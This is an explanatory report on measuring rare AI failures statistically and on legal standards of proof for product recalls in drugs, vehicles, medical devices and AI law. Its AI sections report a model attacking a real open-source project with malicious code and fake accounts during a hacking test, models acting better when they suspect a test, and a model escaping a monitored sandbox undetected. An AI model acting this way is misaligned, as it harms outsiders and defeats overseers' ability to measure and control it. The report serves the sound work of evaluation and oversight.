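Further training changes the model itself, so the patch applies wherever people use the new version. But the model may learn to behave well only in situations that resemble the training examples. Training can also worsen behavior that was fine before, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

A rollback avoids new faults but brings back the old version's faults, as OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o did. It also can't change copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

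### Complaints that looked like normal variation

In early August 2025 some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. When they became more frequent and persistent late that month, the company investigated and found three bugs in the systems that run its models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, one sent requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into answers, and the third made the system choose poorer responses too often.

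The server bug affected Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, according to dates quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025, in *Anthropic status*). At first it misdirected 0.8% of requests. Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues* reports that the share rose after a routine change on August 29 and reached 16% in the worst hour.

An evaluation that averages over all requests would have had difficulty detecting the bug at first. If Claude normally completes 80% of test tasks but only 60% on the wrong servers, the average falls only to 79.84% when 0.8% of requests are affected. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the 5% significance level, Anthropic would need about 770,000 test tasks from before the bug and as many from after it began. With 16% of requests affected, about 2,000 of each would be enough.

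A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to get the same server for follow-up requests, so those users saw Claude become noticeably worse while the average across users barely changed. Comparing each user's recent results with their own earlier ones might therefore have revealed the bug sooner than a larger general test.

Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its tests also missed the faults users described, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Staff had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes, and privacy rules limited their access to conversations. Noise in the evaluations therefore explains some of the month's delay, but probably not all of it.

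Confirming the repairs was easier because engineers can check directly whether requests go to the right servers, without measuring how good the answers are. Anthropic's public log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had found the root causes and deployed repairs by September 12 and closed the incident five days later. Engineers who retrain a model to respond better to someone in distress have no such direct check.

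### OpenAI's figures on users in crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, with estimates of how many users showed signs of a mental health crisis and how much its latest GPT-5 update had improved the model's replies. The user counts below are based on an assumed 800 million weekly users.

| | Possible psychosis or mania | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent |
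|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| People each week | 560,000 | 1.2 million |
| Acceptable replies in OpenAI's automated test, before and after the update | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% |
| Reduction in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI also estimated that in real conversations of both kinds, the update had reduced the rate of unsatisfactory replies by 65%.

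For psychosis and mania, the three measures of the update's improvement differ widely. In the automated test, unsatisfactory replies fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. The estimated reduction was 65% in real conversations and 39% in the clinicians' assessment. Some of the gap arises because the clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, while the automated test compared it with the previous GPT-5. OpenAI had also chosen especially difficult conversations for its tests, so multiplying the remaining 8% by 560,000 would not give a valid estimate of how many people still receive bad replies.

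The automated test for psychosis and mania used more than 1,000 conversations, and a rise from 27% to 92% is far too large to be due to chance. The larger uncertainty is about what counts as a good reply. The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies in total and agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

Counting the people in crisis is harder still, because they are a small share of users. Suppose a detector finds 90% of people with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags only 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. Among 800 million users, it would correctly flag about 500,000 people and wrongly flag about 800,000. OpenAI warned that small differences in method could change its figures significantly. A company comparing two versions of a model should therefore use the same detector for both and have people check a sample of what it flags.

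These figures also describe only ChatGPT's replies, not what happened to the people who read them. The update was still probably an improvement, since the results were better on every measure. OpenAI was right not to wait for proof that the update reduced suicides, because that would have required medical information the company did not have.

### From one attack to a rate

On July 28, 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, they stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. They did not need to know how often models misbehaved to justify stopping the tests.

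UK AISI was testing how well models can hack. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's security filters off. In the worst case, the model attacked a real software project unrelated to the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack caused no real-world harm.

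Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 36%. If only one of the 43 runs included an attack as serious as the one on the software project, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of such attacks would be about 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 8.

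Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted Mythos 5 from just before it submitted the code, this time with a program imitating the internet. They edited its summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Even with 16 such additions, it continued the attack in every replay. When they also added an instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it often said that an attack would harm a real person.

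Replays show how often the model attacks once it has reached that point, but not how often it gets there. The researchers therefore also used 100 new simulated exercises, in each of which the model learned that earlier attempts had failed. They counted how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason models gave for not completing an attack |
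|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

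Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked much less often, while OpenAI's attacked more often with each new version. GPT-5.5's score is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that refrains only because of practical obstacles might attack once it becomes more capable.

Anthropic's newer models did much worse in the company's own tests. After the similar incidents in its own security exercises, Anthropic built an exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. It reported that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. UK AISI had measured 1% and 0.3% for the same two models. Chance can't plausibly explain so large a gap. The exercises were different, and it isn't clear which better predicts what the models would do in ordinary use.

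Anthropic had no known mechanism to check instead, because a search of its training data and methods had not found a definite root cause. It did find that more training on good conduct made models less likely to twist evidence to justify an attack. In July 2026 the company had described its own incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe that its targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased toward that belief, and that it should not have made such a strong claim so soon.

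### How many runs are enough

A large reduction in common misbehavior is easy to confirm. Suppose a patch reduces a model's failure rate from 39% to 3%. Running each version 25 times would give a 94% chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level. The old version would probably fail about ten times, and the new one once or not at all.

Rare misbehavior requires far more runs:

| Fall in the failure rate | Runs needed | Chance of a significant result |
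|---|---|---|
| 39% to 3% | 25 of each version | 94% |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, old rate already known | 48,000 of the new version | 92% |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, old rate unknown | 120,000 of each version | 91% |

These tests would only show that the rate had fallen. By the rule of three, the company would need 300,000 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than 1 in 100,000. It could collect that many short answers to written questions, but each run in Anthropic's incidents took between 10 and 34 hours. At 10 hours each, 300,000 runs would take three million hours of computing.

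Such low rates still matter for a popular product. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means 10,000 bad ones, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 means 1,000. The company can collect enough real conversations within minutes, but it has to identify the failures among them, and a detector's mistakes may easily outnumber the failures.

Guidance on model evaluations increasingly covers error bars, which show how far a score might differ from the true rate by chance. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), a researcher at Anthropic, recommends that evaluators report standard errors, compare two models on the same questions, and calculate beforehand how many questions they need. He also warns against treating related questions as independent. If an evaluator runs each of 100 scenarios ten times and the outcome depends almost entirely on the scenario, the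 1,000 runs provide little more information than 100 runs, one per scenario.

When a model never fails, the usual formula for a standard error gives zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using such formulas with fewer than a few hundred data points. Opus 5.5 never attempted delivery in 100 scenarios, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% on the rate of such attempts, if each scenario counts once.

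UK AISI has published tools for several of these problems. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists one that models the relationships between groups of test questions and another that assesses how reliable AI graders are. A third, optstop, keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough, much like Wald's sequential test.

### When the model suspects a test

None of these methods corrects for a model that behaves better when it detects a test. Suppose a model attacks in 60% of runs when it doesn't detect a test, but never when it does. If it detects 2% of tests, evaluators will measure an attack rate of about 59%. If a later version detects 96% of tests, they will measure 2.4%, even though it still attacks in 60% of runs when it doesn't detect a test. More runs would make the 2.4% estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this bias.

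Anthropic's improvement may be partly due to its later models recognizing tests more often. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Mythos 5's written reasoning mentioned that its conduct might be under test in only 2% of UK AISI's runs, while Anthropic's later models mentioned this much more often. The researchers could not tell how much of the fall in attacks came from better behavior and how much from better recognition of tests. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about this. Anthropic found that extra training reduced biased reasoning, which supports the view that at least some of the improvement is real.

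Newer models more often suspect that they are being tested. In UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in a test of its conduct. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI also says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested.

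A model can mention a possible test without changing its behavior, so it is more useful to know how often suspicion does change it. Anthropic looked for this in the model's internal activity. According to the results quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice in 43% of test conversations, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

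A model that suspects it is in a simulation can also look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that the information from the simulated internet was fabricated. It may have attacked more readily because it thought nobody could be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence, because Mythos 5 called its targets simulated when they were real.

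Evaluators could count only the runs in which the model voiced no suspicion of being tested, but few may be left. If the model voices suspicion in 96% of 300 runs, only 12 remain, and 12 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 22%. The model may also have suspected a test without saying so. Making the tests more realistic would help more than repeating unconvincing ones.

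Companies can also look at real use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. Mythos Preview's most worrying behavior appeared only when Anthropic monitored its use inside the company, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. When Anthropic investigated incidents in its own exercises, it found three in a search of about 141,000 transcripts. It later found that this search had missed some transcripts with internet access, including one with a fourth incident. A wider search of 481 million transcripts, many of them from tests and training, found no others as severe.

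But monitors also miss things. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on this work, describes a test in which models tried to leave a simulated sandbox (an environment meant to keep a model away from other systems) while a monitor watched their actions. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it did try to leave the least protected sandbox, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A company that relied on such a monitor would not count those escapes, and its count could fall after a patch because the model had become better at avoiding detection.

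## What the law requires before a correction

Companies and regulators often have to act before they know how often a product goes wrong, and few of the laws that govern them mention statistical significance. These laws set separate thresholds for when a company must report a suspected flaw, when a regulator may investigate, and when a regulator may compel a correction. In the best-known court ruling on statistical significance, *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered what a drug company had to tell its investors, not any of these three steps.

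### Zicam and the sense of smell

Matrixx Initiatives made Zicam, a zinc-based cold remedy applied inside the nose, which brought in about 70% of the company's sales. According to the law firm Jones Day's summary of the case, *U.S. Supreme Court Rules That a Drug’s Adverse Event Reports May be* (2011), Matrixx began to hear in 1999 of users who had lost their sense of smell. In September 2003 it learned that a doctor, Bruce Jafek, was about to present 11 such cases at a medical conference, and it stopped him from naming Zicam on his poster. It then told investors to expect revenue to grow by more than 50%, and later by 80%. In November it warned them about possible lawsuits without mentioning that two people had already sued.

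In January 2004 the press reported that the FDA was looking into the problem, and Matrixx's shares fell 12% in a day. The company called the suggested link "completely unfounded and misleading" and cited two randomized trials. The price then recovered. When a television program later reported Jafek's findings, the shares fell 23.8% in a day, according to Gibson Dunn (2011), another law firm. Shareholders sued for fraud.

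Matrixx wanted the courts to rule that reports of side effects could matter to investors only if they showed a statistically significant link to the drug. Its lawyer argued that drug companies receive "anecdotal hearsay reports" almost daily, according to the hearing transcript in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Matrixx Initiatives v. James Siracusano* (2011). The worry was reasonable because a cold can itself damage the sense of smell, so some Zicam users would have lost theirs anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *Duty to Disclose to Shareholders* (2011) explains that the trial court had dismissed the suit partly because the shareholders did not claim that Matrixx knew of a "definitive and statistically significant link". Three federal appeals courts had already adopted similar rules.

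All nine justices rejected the rule. They reasoned that statistically significant data may be unavailable when a side effect is rare or subtle, and that doctors can still have a reliable basis for inferring a cause. The FDA sometimes acts on evidence that suggests a causal link without proving it, so reasonable investors might act on such evidence too.

The court's opinion used Zicam as an example. When the FDA warned consumers about the product in 2009, it cited 130 reports of lost smell, published research on zinc, and the fact that few such reports involved other nasal cold remedies. It did not cite a statistically significant difference. Matrixx then recalled the product, as the New York Times reported. The warning came more than five years after Jafek's presentation, so a regulator that does not insist on significance can still be slow.

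The justices said that the mere existence of complaints does not oblige a company to disclose them. "Something more" has to come from the complaints' source, content or context. In this case, three medical experts had told Matrixx about more than ten patients, earlier studies had suggested that zinc in the nose could be harmful, and the company had done no research of its own on the question.

The court ruled only that the suit could go ahead, assuming that the shareholders' allegations were true. Securities law does not oblige a company to volunteer everything that investors might want to know. Matrixx faced a suit because it made optimistic statements that were misleading without the reports. Schachtman Law's *The Matrixx Motion in U.S. v. Harkonen* argues that the court did not need to discuss statistical significance, because information can matter to investors long before anyone has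 shown causation. For the same reason, the case offers little guidance on how much evidence should lead to a recall.

### Cars and the "significant number" of failures

A carmaker in the United States must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect. The carmaker makes that determination itself, which weakens the rule. GM paid a $35 million penalty in May 2014 for reporting its ignition switch defect too late.

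The law does not specify how much evidence NHTSA needs before it investigates, although the agency's officials set themselves a high standard in the Cobalt case. To compel a recall, NHTSA must make a formal decision and give the manufacturer a chance to respond. If the manufacturer still refuses, the government must prove its case in court from the beginning.

The first appeals court ruling on what the government must prove concerned wheels that broke on GM pickup trucks. GM blamed owners who had overloaded the trucks, often with heavy campers. The government collected sworn statements from 160 owners about 436 failures, and a statistician estimated that it could have documented 1,503 failures by contacting every owner known to have reported one. The trial judge held that a large number of failures was a defect whatever the cause. GM wanted to count only failures in trucks that owners had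 used within its specifications.

Leventhal (1975), in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, rejected both positions. A part is defective if it has "a significant number of failures" in normal use, including misuse the manufacturer should expect. If the part is meant to last as long as the vehicle, the government does not have to show why it failed. The manufacturer can then defend itself by proving that owners abused the vehicle in ways the manufacturer could not have foreseen.

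Leventhal defined a "significant" number of failures as more than a trivial number, taking into account the failure rate, the rate for comparable parts, and the part's importance to safety. The term does not refer to a significance test. GM had fitted about 810,000 of the wheels, so even 1,503 failures would be fewer than 1 in 500. The government must show by a preponderance of the evidence that there is a defect, meaning that a defect is more likely than not. GM still won a chance to present its defense because some of the owners' statements described heavily overloaded trucks.

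Two years later, the same court went further in a case about Cadillac steering parts. GM admitted that the parts broke but argued that they did so only in maneuvers such as parking, where a failure was not dangerous. GM won at trial, but the appeals court held that the government should have won without a trial, because drivers lost control of the car whenever the part failed.

### The X-car case

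In 1988, the government lost a case in which it tried to prove a defect from drivers' accounts of skidding. It alleged that the rear wheels of GM's 1980 X-cars, a family of compact models, locked too early during braking, which could make the car spin. NHTSA had more than 4,000 complaints. Twelve drivers testified, and all said they had never experienced anything similar in another car.

Starr (1988), in *United States v. General Motors Corporation*, explains why this was not enough. A wheel should not break in ordinary use, but any car can skid if the road is wet, the tires are worn or the driver brakes too hard. The government therefore had to show that the skids would not have happened without a defect, and drivers could not tell that while driving. The baseline rate for skids was far above zero, so the number of skids meant little without a comparison.

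The comparisons favored GM. The two sides tested 302 X-cars and 528 similar cars, and found nothing unusual about the X-cars' brakes. Publicity had also distorted the complaints. In January 1983 NHTSA gave television networks a film of an X-car spinning out of control, and about 53 million people saw it. GM and NHTSA received more complaints in the next two weeks than in the previous three and a half years. Before the broadcast, they had received only 124 complaints about the 611,651 cars still in their existing form, or about 1 per 4,900, similar to the rate for several other models.

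The tests were strong evidence against a flaw common to every X-car, which the government alleged, but weaker evidence against an intermittent fault, which the drivers had described. GM also relied on accident statistics. The government objected that a rare fault would not show up in them, much as Waymo's overall crash rate is little guide to how its cars behave around school buses. But these doubts did not help the government, because it had the burden of proof.

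The court did not require an engineering explanation, and it said that complaints alone might prove a defect in another case. But GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that NHTSA had closed one investigation after losing a federal appeal, probably this one, and had closed three more because they were similar.

Court cases also take years. NHTSA opened the X-car investigation in 1981, and the trial alone lasted 113 days. GM voluntarily recalled some of the cars in the meantime. Since 1974 NHTSA has been able to order a provisional warning to owners while a case continues, but a warning without a free repair may achieve little. Leventhal cites a Senate report in which 75% of owners responded to recalls when the manufacturer paid for the repair, compared with 7.6% in one case where GM would not pay.

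### Medical devices: significance for minor incidents only

Under the European Union's medical device regulation, statistical significance triggers a legal duty only for less serious problems. A serious incident is one that led, or might have led, to a death, a serious decline in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. Article 87 requires the manufacturer to report it as soon as a causal link with the device is "reasonably possible", and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two for a serious public health threat. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident qualifies must report it anyway.

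Article 88 covers non-serious incidents and side effects that the manufacturer expects. The manufacturer must report these as a trend if their frequency or severity shows a statistically significant increase that could make the device's risks unacceptable in view of its benefits. It chooses the baseline, statistical method and observation period in advance and writes them into its monitoring plan.

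Suppose the maker of an infusion pump expects ten minor display faults a year. At the 5% significance level, it would need to see at least 16 in a year to call the increase significant. If a new flaw doubled the rate, the maker would have an 84% chance of seeing that many within the year. Waiting that long is tolerable for a display fault, but it would be dangerous if the pump sometimes gave ten times the right dose, and the regulation does not allow waiting in that case. A broken defibrillator wire that might have left a patient without a lifesaving shock would likewise be a serious incident by itself.

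The American threshold for reporting is about as low. Under FDA regulations, a manufacturer has 30 days to report once it has information that "reasonably suggests" its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again. The deadline shortens to five working days if the company learns from any information, including a trend analysis, that it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

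These low thresholds make sense because a report has few consequences for the company. Under the regulations, it is not an admission that the device caused the harm, and it doesn't oblige the company to change anything. (Changes to device software have their own approval rules.) To compel a recall, however, the FDA must find a "reasonable probability" that the device would cause death or serious health consequences. It can then order the company to stop distribution immediately, but before ordering a recall it must offer a hearing within ten days. In the EU, an authority can investigate when it has reason to believe that a device may present an unacceptable risk, and can require a correction once its evaluation finds such a risk.

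### AI systems in the European Union

The EU AI Act borrows much of this scheme for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose staff or lenders assess credit. A provider that has reason to think its system does not comply with the Act must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

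Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link with its system or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. The report is again due at the latest 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, or ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that might obscure the cause. A company that wants to retrain a model to see whether the fault disappears should therefore notify them first.

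The definition of a serious incident covers incidents that lead to serious harm, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Unlike the definition for medical devices, it leaves out near misses. If a triage system wrongly sent a patient home and a nurse caught the mistake, the provider might not have to report it under this article, but might still have to correct the system.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law that entered into force on July 27, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Lawmakers had separated the amending law from a larger package to meet the August deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The rules will now take effect on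 December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The incident-reporting article is in a different chapter from the main duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it will probably take effect when those duties do.

Large general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, come under separate rules. Since August 2025, providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" have had to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. It can require a provider to reduce a risk if the Commission's evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", and it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model if necessary. None of these provisions mentions statistical significance.

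### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 1, 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

The law covers four kinds of incident. Three involve actual harm: injury or death after someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), injury or death after developers lose control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The fourth kind does not require actual harm. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls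 in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. In the version the legislature first passed, that period could begin when a developer had enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred.

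These definitions would exclude most of the AI failures in earlier sections. GPT-4o's flattery would probably not have counted under the California law, even if it contributed to several deaths, because the harm was spread over separate conversations. Mythos 5's attack on a software project probably would not have counted either, because it injured nobody and deceived outsiders instead of Anthropic. Both states can seek fines from a company that fails to report, but the reporting rules do not let them order a patch or rollback.

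### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

In 2026, the US government forced the withdrawal of two AI models without a law written for that purpose. On June 12, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) identifies the order as a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Anthropic restored access on July 1, nineteen days later.

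The Commerce Department relied on its power over exports. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department told Anthropic by letter that the company now needed a license. Such a letter lets the department impose a requirement on one company confidentially. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but it applied to foreigners from every country. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

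The law review questions whether this was enough. Giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export, but someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the model's weights or code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers. A company challenged the order in court on June 23.

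The government disclosed very little evidence. Anthropic says the letter gave no details and officials told it only verbally about a possible "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. The jailbreak involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and says other public models could find them without any jailbreak.

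If OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same thing, the demonstration did not show that Fable 5 added any danger. But the jailbreak could still have been harmful, because the method might have worked on more dangerous requests. The government may also have had undisclosed evidence. The absence of known harm is not a strong objection, for the same reason as with Abbott's pacemakers. It is harder to defend the fact that nobody outside the government could tell what standard of proof it had applied, or what Anthropic would have to show to get its models back.

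Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases. It has a commercial interest in that claim, but it also accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) found that the United States had no clear public process for restricting a model, and called for one that would bind later administrations. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the approach "almost vibes-based".

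In October 2026 the legal publication Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice, although a June executive order had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The administration reportedly completed that framework in August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Developers therefore cannot look up how much evidence would lead to another withdrawal.

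The table compares the main rules:

| Rule | Who must show or decide | What, and how strongly | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law, after *Matrixx* | Shareholders | The missing reports would have mattered to a reasonable investor and made the company's statements misleading | No fixed deadline; depends on what the company says |
| US vehicles: report | Manufacturer | It has determined that there is a safety defect | 5 working days |
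| US vehicles: compelled recall | Government; manufacturer must prove unforeseeable abuse | More likely than not, a significant number of failures and an unreasonable risk | No fixed deadline; can take years in court |
| EU devices: serious incident | Manufacturer | A causal link is reasonably possible | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a public health threat |
| EU devices: lesser incidents | Manufacturer | A statistically significant increase that could make the risks unacceptable | Observation period set in its own plan |
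| US devices: report | Manufacturer | Information reasonably suggests that the device may have contributed to death or serious injury | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
| US devices: compelled recall | FDA | A reasonable probability of death or serious health consequences | Distribution stops at once; hearing within 10 days |
| EU high-risk AI: serious incident | Provider | A causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure; probably from December 2027 |
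| EU high-risk AI: compelled correction | National authority | The system presents a risk and breaks the Act's rules | At most 15 working days after the order |
| California frontier AI: report | Developer | A critical safety incident has occurred | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| New York frontier AI: report | Developer | A safety incident covered by the law has occurred | 72 hours, from January 2027 |
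| US export order of June 2026 | Commerce Department | No published standard of proof | Immediately |

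## Who should have to prove what

A European device maker must report an incident that its product might reasonably have caused, whereas the US government may have to spend years in court to make a carmaker recall a defective part. Lawmakers and judges chose these standards. People disagree about how they should have chosen, which mistakes do more damage, and whether companies that ask for more evidence really want it.

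### How serious a mistake would be

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that nobody can set a standard of proof without judging how bad the possible mistakes are. He started from the premise that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on what would happen if the hypothesis were false, and the cost rule expresses this relationship in numbers. Rudner would want much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

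In the drug example, the claim that the product is safe needs strong support. Under a conventional significance test, by contrast, the product is treated as sound until the evidence of harm passes a threshold. Rudner's reasoning can therefore justify shifting the burden of proof as well as changing the threshold. If a missed flaw would be far worse than a needless correction, the company should have to show that its product is safe. The FAA did roughly the reverse when it assumed, with little evidence, that pilots would cope with the 737 MAX's faulty software.

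Austin Bradford Hill, a medical statistician who helped link smoking to lung cancer, applied similar reasoning to public health. Hill (1965), in *The Environment and Disease*, gives three examples:

- "Relatively slight" evidence might be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, because little harm follows if the suspicion is wrong.
- "Fair" evidence might justify replacing a workplace oil that probably causes cancer with one that doesn't.
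- "Very strong" evidence should come before making people burn a fuel they dislike, or give up cigarettes, fats and sugar.

These examples mostly consider the harm of acting needlessly, but the harm of doing nothing matters too. Hill cites annual lung cancer death rates among doctors of 0.07 per 1,000 for non-smokers and 2.27 per 1,000 for those who smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day. Over 30 years, the difference comes to nearly 7 deaths per 100 heavy smokers. Suppose a smoker would accept a 1% chance of dying in exchange for 30 more years of smoking. By the cost rule, that person should quit once the probability that smoking causes the extra deaths passes about 15%, which is far short of very strong evidence. Hill, however, was discussing whether to make people stop. A ban also overrides those who would rather take the risk, so it needs more evidence than a warning.

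Hill thought evidence could be strong without a significance test or a known mechanism. Among about 1,000 workers and pensioners of a Welsh nickel refinery, 16 died of lung cancer in ten years, when national rates would have predicted about one. Chance alone would produce that many deaths less than once in a trillion times. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, but Hill saw no reason to hesitate in calling the work a grave hazard. The refinery had changed its process in 1923, before anyone recognized the danger, and Hill reports no excess of lung cancer among men who started work there after that year.

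Hill also warned against rigid rules of evidence. *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* criticizes teachers for turning his nine considerations for judging causation into a checklist anyway, while largely ignoring what he wrote about policy.

### Reporting a probability and leaving the decision to others

If, as Rudner argues, scientists must weigh the consequences of error before accepting a hypothesis, then a company's engineers or a regulator's statisticians are making decisions that the public might want to make for itself. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replies that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting any, and let other people decide what to do.

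Jeffrey, also a philosopher, gives the example of a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. A doctor might want to give it to children, and a vet might want to give it to pet monkeys. The probability could be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children, so no single verdict of "safe" would suit both. Similarly, if engineers report a 30% probability of a flaw in the delivery robots, the company can impose a cheap speed limit and still decide against withdrawing them.

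Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30%, which could also be a harmful mistake. Jeffrey answers that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but concedes that this is one of the most serious difficulties for his view.

How scientists report a probability affects who decides how much risk to accept. The FAA's engineers gave a single risk estimate for the 737 MAX, and so made part of that decision themselves. If they had given a range, they would have left the decision to the review board.

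In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, another philosopher, Heather Douglas, shows that such choices can start much earlier. She examines a 1978 study in which Dow Chemical scientists gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and looked for liver tumors. Pathologists examined the same slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumors. In 1990, seven experts settled the slides they disagreed on by majority vote. Calling borderline growths harmless makes dioxin look safer and may lead to weak regulation, while calling them cancerous may burden industry needlessly. Hiding the doses from the pathologists could not fully solve the problem, because other liver damage revealed which rats had received more dioxin.

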